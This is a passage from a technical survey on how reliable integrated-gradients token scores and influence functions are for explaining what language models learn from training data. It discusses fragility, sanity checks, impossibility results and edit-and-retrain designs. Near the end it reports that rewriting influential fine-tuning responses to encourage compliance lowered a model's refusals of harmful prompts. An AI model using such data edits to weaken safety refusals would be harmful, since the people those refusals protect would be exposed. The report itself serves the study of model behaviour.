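For an autoregressive model, the concentration on early tokens would be especially hard to recognise. The first token of a training text is part of the context for every later prediction, so a high score may be accurate, but an attention sink near the zero baseline would also raise its score. Recomputing the scores with a different baseline, or without the part of the path nearest zero, would show how much of the concentration depends on that region. Shortening the path changes the total that the scores should add up to, so the completeness check then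 has to use the influence at the new starting point.

Each integration point requires a double backward pass, so it makes sense to switch to midpoints before adding more points. The completeness check takes little compute because it requires only the influence scores of the real text and the baseline, both computed with the same vector H⁻¹∇L(test).

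## Instability and proven limits of integrated gradients

Token scores from integrated gradients can be unreliable even after the baseline, path and number of points are fixed. The scores can change when the model's behaviour hasn't, and they can stay the same when the model has learned something different. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on class outputs, often for images, so extending it to influence scores depends partly on argument.

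### Shifting every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that classify handwritten digits identically but receive differently coded images. The first takes pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If m is the shift, and w and b₁ are the weights and bias of a unit in the first layer, the new bias is

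b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

This cancels the shift, because wᵀ(x + m) + b₂ = wᵀx + b₁. Every later layer receives the same numbers in both networks, so the networks have the same predictions and the same gradients with respect to the pixels.

Plain gradient heatmaps were therefore identical, but gradient times input changed because it multiplies the same gradient by a different pixel value. Integrated gradients changed with a baseline of zeros but not with a baseline set to the darkest pixel value in the data. The zero baseline is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. In a linear model with a weight of 1, a pixel of 0.8 scores 0.8 against the zero baseline before the shift and −0.2 after it. With the darkest value as the baseline, the score stays at 0.8 because the baseline moves from 0 to −1 along with the images.

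The darkest-pixel baseline also failed when the shift varied from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues used a faint drawing of a cat as the shift, and the cat appeared in the heatmap for a digit. Adding the same drawing to the baseline would have removed the cat from the heatmap.

A similar shift is possible in a BERT classifier, which adds each token embedding to a vector for the token's position. Adding a constant vector to all the token embeddings and subtracting it from all the position vectors leaves every output the same, but it changes what an all-zero token embedding represents, and so changes the scores from a zero baseline. The mask embedding and the average embedding of the vocabulary move with the shift, so scores from those baselines stay the same. This is a reason to prefer a baseline defined by the model's vocabulary, although it doesn't show that a mask carries no information.

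Shifting the inputs can also change the influence score. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the gradient dot product depends on the input encoding. The exact inverse Hessian cancels this effect, but damping makes the cancellation imperfect.

### Small changes to the input

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) looked for changes to an image that were too small to notice and kept the predicted class the same, but altered the explanation. It used two measures of how much the explanation changed. Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole ranking of pixels before and after the change, and is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that remain in the top k.

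They first moved each pixel value up or down by 8 at random in 512 correctly classified photographs. For all three methods tested, including integrated gradients, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This measure is strict because a neighbouring pixel doesn't count as a match, and the overall shape of the heatmaps stayed much the same. Deliberately chosen changes of the same size had a much larger effect. In a photograph of a truck, one such change moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck. The attacks also worked on integrated gradients, although it was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

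Influence rankings were also fragile. Ghorbani and colleagues trained the last layer of an image classifier on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers, then altered 200 test pictures. After a targeted change of up to 8 per pixel, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random changes of about 10 lowered the rank correlation to 0.8.

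#### The role of curvature

A gradient is stable only if it changes slowly as the input moves. For a model output S and a small change δ,

∇ₓS(x + δ) − ∇ₓS(x) ≈ Kδ

where K is the matrix of second derivatives of S with respect to the input, not the parameters as in H. In a linear model K is zero and the gradient is the same everywhere.

Ghorbani and colleagues work through the simplest curved case, S = g(w · x), in which every coordinate of the gradient changes by the same relative amount:

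(w · δ) × g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

Suppose the weight vector w has length 1 and its d coordinates are equal in size. Moving each input coordinate by ε in the worst direction makes w · δ equal to ε√d, while choosing the directions at random typically gives a size of about ε. A 200-token review has 153,600 embedding coordinates, so the worst direction has about 390 times the effect of a random one.

This explains how a small change can greatly alter the size of the gradient, but not how it can reorder the features, because all the scores change by the same factor. Reordering requires at least two units with different weights. Their contributions to the gradient can then change by different factors, so the features that feed one unit can come to rank above those that feed the other.

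Integrated gradients averages over a path, which dampens the effect of curvature without removing it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove a limit on how fast the score for coordinate i can change as the input moves:

M + (rᵢ/2) × L

M is the function's steepest slope in that coordinate, rᵢ is the width of the range the coordinate can take, and L is the greatest rate at which the gradient can change. The factor of one half arises because when the input moves, a point partway along the path moves only part of that distance.

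The limit requires a smooth gradient, which ReLU networks lack. For max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), the input (1, 0.99) gives scores of 1 and 0, while (0.99, 1) gives 0 and 1. All the credit switches from one feature to the other although the inputs are almost the same. BERT's smooth activation function rules out such jumps, but the model's scores can still change quickly.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that such results don't mean the method has miscalculated. The gradient correctly measures the model's sensitivity at both inputs, and the model behaves differently at two nearly identical points. Their attacks rely on continuous pixel values, whereas the smallest edit to a real text replaces or deletes a token, which a reader can see.

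### Why token scores for influence may be less stable

Integrated gradients adds up first derivatives when applied to a class output, but mixed second derivatives, ∇ₓ∇L, when applied to an influence score. Ghorbani and colleagues used mixed second derivatives of this kind to choose their attacks on influence rankings, but did not measure how stable these derivatives are. There are three reasons to infer that they are less stable than ordinary gradients.

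One source of instability is that the mixed derivative can be the small difference between two larger effects, as it was for the rating in the worked example. Take a model with a single weight of 1 and a positive training example with input x. The loss gradient with respect to x has size e = σ(−x), and the mixed derivative is proportional to e − e(1 − e)x. As x goes from 1.2 to 1.4, the size of the loss gradient falls by 15%, from 0.231 to 0.198, but the mixed derivative changes sign, from +0.018 to −0.024.

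Differentiation also magnifies small, rapid variations in a function. For example, adding 0.01 sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01, but changes its slope by up to 1 and its second derivative by up to 100. Finally, the calculation multiplies the mixed derivative by H⁻¹∇L(test), and the inverse Hessian magnifies any error in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Damping limits this magnification to a factor of 1/λ.

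Averaging along the path should offset some of this instability. The sum of the token scores is also safer than the individual scores, because one can compute it from two influence scores without the mixed derivative. One could measure the instability directly by making the same small random changes to the embeddings and comparing how much each kind of token score changes.

### Randomising the model

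A model with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a trained one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that several methods gave similar heatmaps for both. Sundararajan and Taly replied with *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods…* (2018), which shows the sum of the raw integrated gradients scores under each heatmap. That sum approximates the difference in class score between the image and a black baseline, so it can reveal a change that is hidden when the heatmap is rescaled to a fixed colour range.

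In a later, larger study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, then trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

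The outline remains because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ doesn't depend on the weights, so the black background still scores zero with a black baseline. A heatmap that picks out the object is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned to recognise it.

Later work disputes how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that their outcome depends on the data. It uses images of two objects, only one of which determines the label, so an accurate heatmap has to highlight that object and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both pass this version, so it gives no reason to prefer either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises randomising the weights from the output layer down. Passing is weak evidence in a method's favour, since a method that generated meaningless numbers from the weights would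 pass too.

#### Randomised text classifiers

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the tests with a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. After randomisation, the median cosine similarity between the new and original token scores was close to zero. They conclude that integrated gradients is more sensitive to the model's weights on text than on images. They argue that this is because embeddings, unlike images, have no visible structure such as the outline of a bird, and because summing a token's coordinates cancels much of the input factor's contribution.

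The comparison is less clear than it seems because it uses different measures for images and text. For images, it emphasises structural similarity, which responds to outlines. Rank correlation on images also fell to about zero after the first randomisation. The text result is based on about ten sentences and uses summed scores. Norms, which don't cancel as sums can, could still reflect embedding size when the weights are random.

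*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports that explanations of an untrained text classifier described its behaviour better than random token scores did, and treats this as evidence against the explanation methods. But even an untrained network computes some function of its input, and a method that finds the tokens this function depends on is arguably working correctly. The result suggests that a faithful explanation is not evidence that the model has learned anything useful.

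### Agreement between training runs

The random seed sets a network's initial weights and often the order of its training data. Two runs with different seeds can reach the same accuracy and agree on almost every prediction. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* found that explanations often ranked the tokens differently for text classifiers that differed only in their initial weights, even though the paper treats these classifiers as functionally equivalent.

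The measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both top lists divided by the number in at least one. If two lists of ten share six tokens, their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. *More Than Words* (2021) applied the same two tests to scores for whole sentences. With SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, sentence scores agreed better than token scores across initialisations in 8 of 12 comparisons. With integrated gradients, sentence scores also agreed better across initialisations in most cases, but did worse in the test with an untrained model. Larger units may therefore give more repeatable but less detailed explanations.

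*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found similar instability when it compared pairs of training runs on the same data. The classifiers agreed on the vast majority of inputs, but attributions from four methods generally showed low agreement between runs, reaching acceptable levels in only a few conditions.

This doesn't violate implementation invariance, which covers only networks that compute exactly the same function. Two classifiers can assign the same labels with different probabilities and very different gradients. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) shows that someone can give a model almost arbitrary gradients, and so misleading gradient explanations, without changing its predicted labels.

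Disagreement can also be unavoidable. Suppose "great" and "8/10" always appear together in the training reviews. One run might give them weights of 1 and 2, and another 2 and 1. The two models make the same prediction for every such review, but the rating matters more in the first and "great" matters more in the second. A single ranking that puts one word above the other must be wrong about one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general, computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated in this way. Ranking the two words as tied avoids the contradiction, but the ranking is then incomplete.

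A heatmap for one classifier can be accurate even if another training run gives a different one. But a claim that ratings in the training data teach sentiment classifiers to rely on ratings needs several runs, because it is about training in general. The seed also affects the example's influence score, which integrated gradients divides among its tokens, so a comparison between runs should report that score as well as the token scores.

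### What the axioms leave open

Two uniqueness claims by Sundararajan and colleagues are too strong: that only path methods satisfy their main axioms, and that only the straight line also preserves symmetry.

In the cost-sharing theorem behind the first claim, x is a list of customers' demands and F(x) is the cost of meeting them. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the theorem assumes zero demand costs nothing, more demand never lowers the cost, F is smooth, and no customer pays a negative share. But a neural network's output can fall as an input grows, and its attributions can be negative.

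Without those assumptions, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (0.5, 1), one such path raises x₁ to 1, then x₂ to 1, then lowers x₁ to 0.5. These steps change F by 0, +1 and −0.5, so x₁ scores −0.5 and x₂ scores +1. The scores add up to the correct total of 0.5, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers F.

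Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may have a negative score if the function never falls as any input moves from its baseline value towards its real value. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages over paths that never double back. They extend the result to many networks with ReLU units, under some conditions on the paths. It is still unknown whether the original axioms allow methods that don't average over paths.

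The claim about symmetry fails even among paths that never double back. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives a counterexample for two inputs between 0 and 1, with the path

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

When both features start at the same value and end at the same value, this path follows the straight line, so it treats them equally. Otherwise it curves. For F = x₁x₂, a baseline of zeros and an input of (1, 0.5), integrated gradients gives each feature 0.25, while the curved path gives 0.4 and 0.1. Symmetry doesn't help us choose between these answers.

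The gaps leave the axioms that integrated gradients satisfies intact. They weaken the argument that anyone who accepts those axioms must use it.

### Questions that the scores can't settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine what a user can learn about a model from a feature's score. They consider questions about the model near the real input, such as whether the output would rise, or change at all, if the feature increased slightly. Their theorem covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

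The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over an interval around its real value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that interval.
- The set of models that the user considers possible is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

A single feature is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the real input be 1. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whichever complete method the user chooses. All four of these functions start at f(0) = 0:

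| Function | From 0 to 0.5 | From 0.5 onwards | Score at x = 1 | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | slope 1 | slope 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | slope 3 | slope −1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | slope 2 | flat | 1 | 0 |
| D | slope −2 | slope 2 | 0 | 2 |

A, B and C have the same score, but a small increase in x would raise A's output, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. D has a score of zero, although it has the steepest slope of the four at the real input.

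Suppose a user sees a score of 1 and answers "rising" with probability r. The answer is right for A with probability r and for B with probability 1 − r. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the score and guessed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds for any pair of local behaviours. For any score and any behaviour near the input, some model in the set has both, because its behaviour further away can be chosen to produce that score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs. If a model depends on only one feature, that feature must receive the whole difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline.

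The plain gradient has an advantage over integrated gradients in a small enough neighbourhood. It measures the local slope without using a baseline, so it distinguishes A, B and C. Its predictions can still be wrong for larger changes.

#### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and training might never produce a model like B. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common than this suggests. One is a family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. With suitable baselines, the score at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope for between a quarter and a half of these functions.

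They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none on text. For 20 test examples, they measured how the output changed as one feature moved by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores could predict the change. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model near the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. They ran integrated gradients with only 20 points and two baselines, and it generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's minimum.

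The theorem doesn't automatically apply to influence scores either, because the researchers did not show that influence, as a function of the training text, can take every shape their second assumption requires. The same mismatch can still occur, as it did in the small film-review classifier, where "8/10" had a positive score from a zero baseline but a negative slope at the real review. Anyone who took the positive score to mean that slightly more of the rating would make the review more influential would be wrong.

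#### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' own answer is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model to find out. To learn whether an output responds to a feature, they evaluate the model at n random values of that feature near the real one and look for a change of at least ε. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature and the interval has width δ, this test never reports a response that isn't there. It detects a real one with probability

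1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give a probability of about 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially when several features can change together. For ten features, the researchers estimate that roughly 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of real responses.

Questions about words are often narrower than this. For example, we can check whether masking "8/10" would lower a training review's estimated influence by comparing the review's influence scores with and without the mask. The instability of token scores and the impossibility theorem don't affect this comparison.

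## Testing whether highlighted tokens carry the influence

Comparing a review's influence scores with and without a mask measures a change in an estimate. It doesn't show what would happen if someone edited the review and trained the model again. Readers may take a highlighted token to support any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the influence score depends on the token | scores for the original and edited text, computed on the same trained model |
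| Retraining: editing the token and training again would change the prediction | models trained on the original data, the edited data and data with control edits |
| Learning: the model acquired the behaviour from the token | the behaviour weakens when the token and others that teach the same thing are gone, and appears when they are put back |
| Explanation: the token helps a reader understand the behaviour | readers who see the highlights predict the model's answers better than readers who see other highlights |

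Sensitivity is the claim that takes the least compute to check, because checking it requires no training. The claim should still be worded carefully, because Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that a score measured against a baseline does not necessarily predict the effect of a small edit.

Because training data is repetitive, removing a token and retraining may barely change a model even if it learned from that token. Suppose 100 training reviews each contain only "8/10", and a linear model learns one weight w for the rating by minimising 100(1 − w)² + w². The best weight is 100/101, or 0.9901. Deleting the rating from one review lowers it to 0.9900, while deleting it from all 100 lowers it to zero. The effects of the 100 single deletions add up to about 1% of the effect of deleting all the ratings together. A test that edits one review at a time would therefore find almost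 no effect, even though the model learned the weight entirely from these ratings.

An edit can also change a prediction even if the model learned nothing from the original token. Replacing "the" with "2/10" in many positive reviews would teach the model a misleading new pattern, but that wouldn't mean "the" was important. Masking words in the toxic tweets avoided this problem only because it didn't change the training data.

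Testing the explanation claim requires human participants. The user study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared explanation methods, but none of its nine students saw random highlights. A better study would show two groups the same training examples, with real highlights for one group and random highlights for the other, and ask both to predict the model's answers to new inputs.

### Errors inherited from the influence estimate

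Every token score in a training example uses the same vector s = H⁻¹∇L(test), so errors in s affect all of them. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured the size of errors in influence estimates. They trained small networks on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, they took the most influential sixth of the training examples and compared their estimated influence with the results of retraining.

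Influence estimates were much more accurate for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so the researchers had to add a damping term. The estimates were also less accurate for larger networks. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and accuracy had dropped considerably by a depth of eight layers. The loss also curved more steeply in the deeper networks, which makes an approximation based on tiny parameter changes less accurate.

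These results use the exact Hessian, so better approximations of H⁻¹ would not remove the errors. Sampling the inverse instead of computing it made the estimates only slightly worse, though the extra error grew with depth. On larger image datasets, accuracy also varied with the test example. The exact figures come from a single test flower, which is a narrow basis. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examines such experiments and describes the reason for the fragility as unclear.

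Basu and colleagues retrained on Iris starting from the trained parameters rather than a new random initialisation, so even the correlation of 0.97 measures agreement with a continuation of the same training run.

#### What the formula estimates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that for neural networks the formula approximates something other than leave-one-out retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. Write θ₀ for the trained parameters and D(θ, θ₀) for a measure of how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved. The response is the θ that minimises

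D(θ, θ₀) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² + εL(z, θ)

The first two terms, which correspond to the Gauss–Newton matrix G and the damping λI, keep the model near θ₀, and the third changes the weight of example z. The formula therefore estimates how this particular model would respond to a small change in that weight. Leave-one-out retraining instead measures what a new training run would have produced without z, and that run can end at quite different parameters.

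A token score can thus accurately predict the effect of the nudge but not the effect of retraining. Two experiments with the same edit can test these predictions separately. The first minimises the expression above, with εL(z̃, θ) − εL(z, θ) as its last term, to check the calculation. The second trains the model from the beginning to check whether the scores predict the effect of retraining. If the scores match the results of the first experiment but not the second, a more accurate Hessian won't help.

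#### A correct total with the wrong tokens

Checking the influence of a whole example does not validate its token scores. Take a text with three tokens and a model with two parameters. Suppose that the correct s is (1, 0) but the estimate is (1, 0.5). The output-token scores, s · ∇ℓₜ, are then:

| Token | Loss gradient | Correct score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
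| C | (0, −2) | 0 | −1 |
| Total | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The errors on B and C cancel, so the text's total influence is exactly right. But the heatmap ranks B above A and gives a large negative score to C, which has no influence. Leave-one-out tests on whole examples, including those by Basu and colleagues, cannot detect this kind of error.

### An edit-and-retrain test

A direct test of the retraining claim would edit the highlighted tokens and train again:

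1. Choose a behaviour and divide its test examples into two sets. Use one to compute the token scores and keep the other for measuring the effect.
2. Select the influential training examples, score their tokens, and fix both lists before any retraining.
3. Edit the k highest-scoring tokens in each selected example.
4. Make control datasets by applying the same edit to k other tokens in the same examples. Choose them at random in one dataset and match them to the highlighted tokens for frequency in another.
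5. Train on every dataset from several random initialisations. Use the same initialisations, data order and settings for each dataset.
6. Compare the losses on the reserved test examples, pairing the runs that share an initialisation.

The edit has to match the type of score being tested. For an output-token score, the test should drop the token's term from the loss but leave the token in the context. For an input-token score, it should change the context and keep every target the same. Deleting the token changes both the context and the targets, so it doesn't fairly test either score. For a film-review classifier, masking the word is enough because the words are only inputs.

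Frequency matching matters because random tokens are mostly common words such as "the" and "of", while highlighted words tend to be rarer and more informative. Removing the highlighted words may therefore damage a review more even if the influence calculation is useless. Matching the tokens for gradient norm as well would address Liu and Yang's objection that influence functions overrate tokens with large gradients. Another possible control is to edit the tokens that ordinary integrated gradients selects for the class output. If those edits affect the test examples as much as edits to the highlighted tokens do, computing influence was unnecessary.

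#### How many seeds and how many edits

Removing one training example changes the loss by about score/n, and a token accounts for only part of that score. Random variation between training runs can easily hide such a small effect. Suppose the paired difference in loss between two datasets has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, and the edits change the loss by 0.005. The average over k seeds has a standard error of 0.02/√k, so the effect is twice the standard error at 64 seeds. If editing more tokens raised the effect to 0.05, a few seeds would be enough.

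A sign test needs at least five seeds to reach the usual 5% threshold. If the highlighted tokens were no different from the controls, each paired comparison would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would favour the highlighted tokens with probability 1/32, or about 3%. With four seeds the probability is 1/16, or about 6%.

It also makes sense to repeat the test with more and more of the influential examples. If the data is redundant, as with the 100 ratings, the effect may stay close to zero until most copies of the pattern are gone. A null result from a few edits would then be weak evidence about what the model learned.

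#### The same design with sentences

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on whole sentences. They trained language models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and measured how strongly the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones in 15 areas of English grammar. For each area, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction being tested, about 2.5% of the data. As a control, they removed random sentences of the same length and similar average word frequency. They used the original initialisation and data order for each run, and tested on sentence pairs that they hadn't used to compute influence.

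Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched ones in all 15 areas and for all five initialisations. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It also exceeded the loss from removing sentences chosen for their similar vocabulary. Removing the sentences selected for one area lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points in that area, but by only 0.3 in other areas.

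This is strong evidence that influence scores can be used to find sentences that matter for training, at least in small models and in bulk. It doesn't show which words in those sentences mattered, and Dai and colleagues caution that it also doesn't show that the scores predict the size of the effect. Such tests are rare because they take so much compute. This one required 270 training runs and about 5,700 GPU-hours.

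Meng and colleagues substituted words, and Zhang and colleagues retrained models, but neither study compares highlighted tokens with matched tokens over several seeds. The more recent experiments below don't either.

### Suppressing toxic tokens

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this in a language model. It aims to stop a model from learning to produce toxic text. The researchers first tried removing whole documents from the training data of Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, choosing those with high influence on toxic completions. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model's predictions of ordinary text much worse.

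They therefore moved from documents to tokens. With the sign used here, the score for training token t is

[∇L(toxic) − ∇L(safe)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₜ

where L(toxic) and L(safe) are the average losses on toxic and harmless completions. This is the output-token score for a difference between two sets of queries. The subtraction is meant to reduce the scores of common words and punctuation, which affect both sets. Coalson and colleagues print the formula with log-likelihoods in place of losses and without the minus sign that this requires. This is presumably a misprint, since it would select tokens that discourage toxicity.

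Taking the highest-scoring tokens directly didn't work well. Instead, the method treats the top 1% of scores as toxic and ranks documents by how many such tokens they contain and how high the scores are. It goes down the list, selecting each toxic token and one neighbour on either side, until it has 2% of all the training tokens. A new model then trains on the loss

−Σ log p(xₜ), over tokens not selected, + λ Σ log p(xₜ), over selected tokens

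where each probability is conditional on the preceding tokens. With λ = 0, the model skips the selected tokens as targets but still reads them as context. With λ = 1, the default, training pushes their probability down.

The table gives the results for Pythia-1B, trained on a billion tokens of web text. The researchers generated 25 continuations for each prompt and scored them with a toxicity classifier. "Maximum toxicity" is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts. "Toxic prompts" is the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

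| Method | Maximum toxicity | Toxic prompts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.585 | 59.1 | 18.7 |
| removing documents with listed words | 0.458 | 44.8 | 18.5 |
| removing documents flagged by the classifier | 0.375 | 35.7 | 18.6 |
| fine-tuning on human preferences | 0.437 | 43.3 | 19.1 |
| steering each output with a reward model | 0.162 | 13.8 | – |
| IF-GUIDE | 0.118 | 6.5 | 22.2 |

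The token scores clearly helped to produce a less toxic model, but these comparisons change both which text is selected and how training uses it. Removing a document is a weaker intervention than training a model against its words. The fairest evidence about the scores comes from a run with λ = 0 on Pythia-410M, because it changes only what the output-token score describes, the weight on predicting the selected tokens. In that run, maximum toxicity fell from 0.571 to 0.30, while removing the documents that the classifier flagged lowered it to 0.356. With the penalty, it fell further, to 0.14.

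Coalson and colleagues report no control runs that suppress random tokens, tokens matched for frequency, or words from the list of offensive terms. They also don't report repeating runs with different seeds. Without the word-list control, it is hard to know how much the influence calculation adds to a search for swear words. General damage to the model could also explain some of the drop in toxicity, since perplexity rose by 19% in the table. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because applying the method while fine-tuning existing models cut maximum toxicity by a factor of 3 to 4.9 and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

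#### The neighbours of the highlighted tokens

One supporting experiment matters more for heatmaps than the main result. After ordinary training, Pythia-410M gave toxic continuations for 57.5% of prompts. Penalising only the high-scoring tokens lowered this to 43%. Also penalising one neighbour on each side of them lowered it to 9%, but with two on each side it rose back to 45%.

The number of penalised tokens doesn't explain the benefit of including the first neighbour. Penalising only the top 1% of a billion tokens, or 10 million, left maximum toxicity at 0.44, while penalising 5 million tokens, neighbours included, brought it down to 0.32. The scores seem more reliable for locating the right places in the text than the right tokens, which fits the way toxic remarks extend over several words. The exact figures are not dependable, because the results reversed sharply with two neighbours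 and appear to come from single runs.

The model used to compute the scores made little difference. Tokens selected with one model also worked on others, with maximum toxicity changing by no more than 0.044. This is useful because scoring a billion tokens took 145 GPU hours with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but 7.5 with Pythia-160M and some shortcuts. But the similar results across models also suggest that the scores mostly identify toxic language in the data rather than something specific to how one model learned.

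The experiment therefore supports the retraining claim for about 20 million tokens together, but not the learning claim for any particular token. The penalty also teaches the model something that the original text did not.

### Reweighting and rewriting

If the influence formula predicts the effects of retraining, giving helpful examples more weight should strengthen a behaviour and deleting them should weaken it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on a model's willingness to say that it can't answer an unanswerable question. They ranked 64,000 instruction examples by influence on 300 such answers and took the 1,600 most helpful and the 1,600 most harmful. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, after deleting each group or doubling its weight.

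Neither intervention had a reliable effect. The results were unstable, often no better than for random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weights and the number of examples did not produce a consistent pattern.

The researchers then kept the instructions in the same examples and replaced the responses with general statements that the model could not answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer:

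| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting influential examples had more effect than rewriting random ones in every case, though the margin was small for the harmful examples on Gemma. Rewriting also led to some unnecessary refusals. OLMo2-7B's refusals were right 77% of the time with the original data and 68% after the harmful examples were rewritten. Replacing the responses with agreement to answer had the opposite effect.

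When Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests, helpful examples had a less consistent advantage over random ones. Rewriting the responses in helpful examples to encourage compliance lowered OLMo2-7B's score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.792 to 0.334, but doing the same with random examples lowered it almost as much, to 0.346. The gap was much wider on another set, where the score was 0.416 with helpful examples and 0.631 with random ones.

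The researchers recomputed influence for the rewritten examples without retraining, keeping the trained model and its curvature fixed. The scores rose, and those of the harmful examples changed sign. The formula therefore correctly predicted the direction of the rewriting effect, although its predictions for deletion and extra weight failed. One possible reason is that a rewritten response adds a strong new signal, whereas deletion removes one of many sources for something the model may already know from pre-training. That could also help explain why deletion worked for Dai and colleagues, who trained from scratch and removed the same share of the data.

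Replacing a token tests something different from removing it. Replacing "8/10" with "2/10" may have a large effect because the new rating contradicts the label, even if the old one had little influence. The edit-and-retrain test should therefore include plain removal, and any replacement needs a control that puts the same new words in other places. Choosing new words by their influence may not be enough to produce an effect in language models. Luo and colleagues report that Infusion, an earlier method that uses influence functions to make small changes to training examples, changed behaviour reliably only in image models.

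### Format and content

A highlighted token can also affect a prediction for a reason the reader doesn't expect. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) investigated whether two fine-tuning examples have similar gradients because they involve the same task or because their answers look alike. Existing datasets can't separate these explanations, since questions on the same subject often share a format such as multiple choice.

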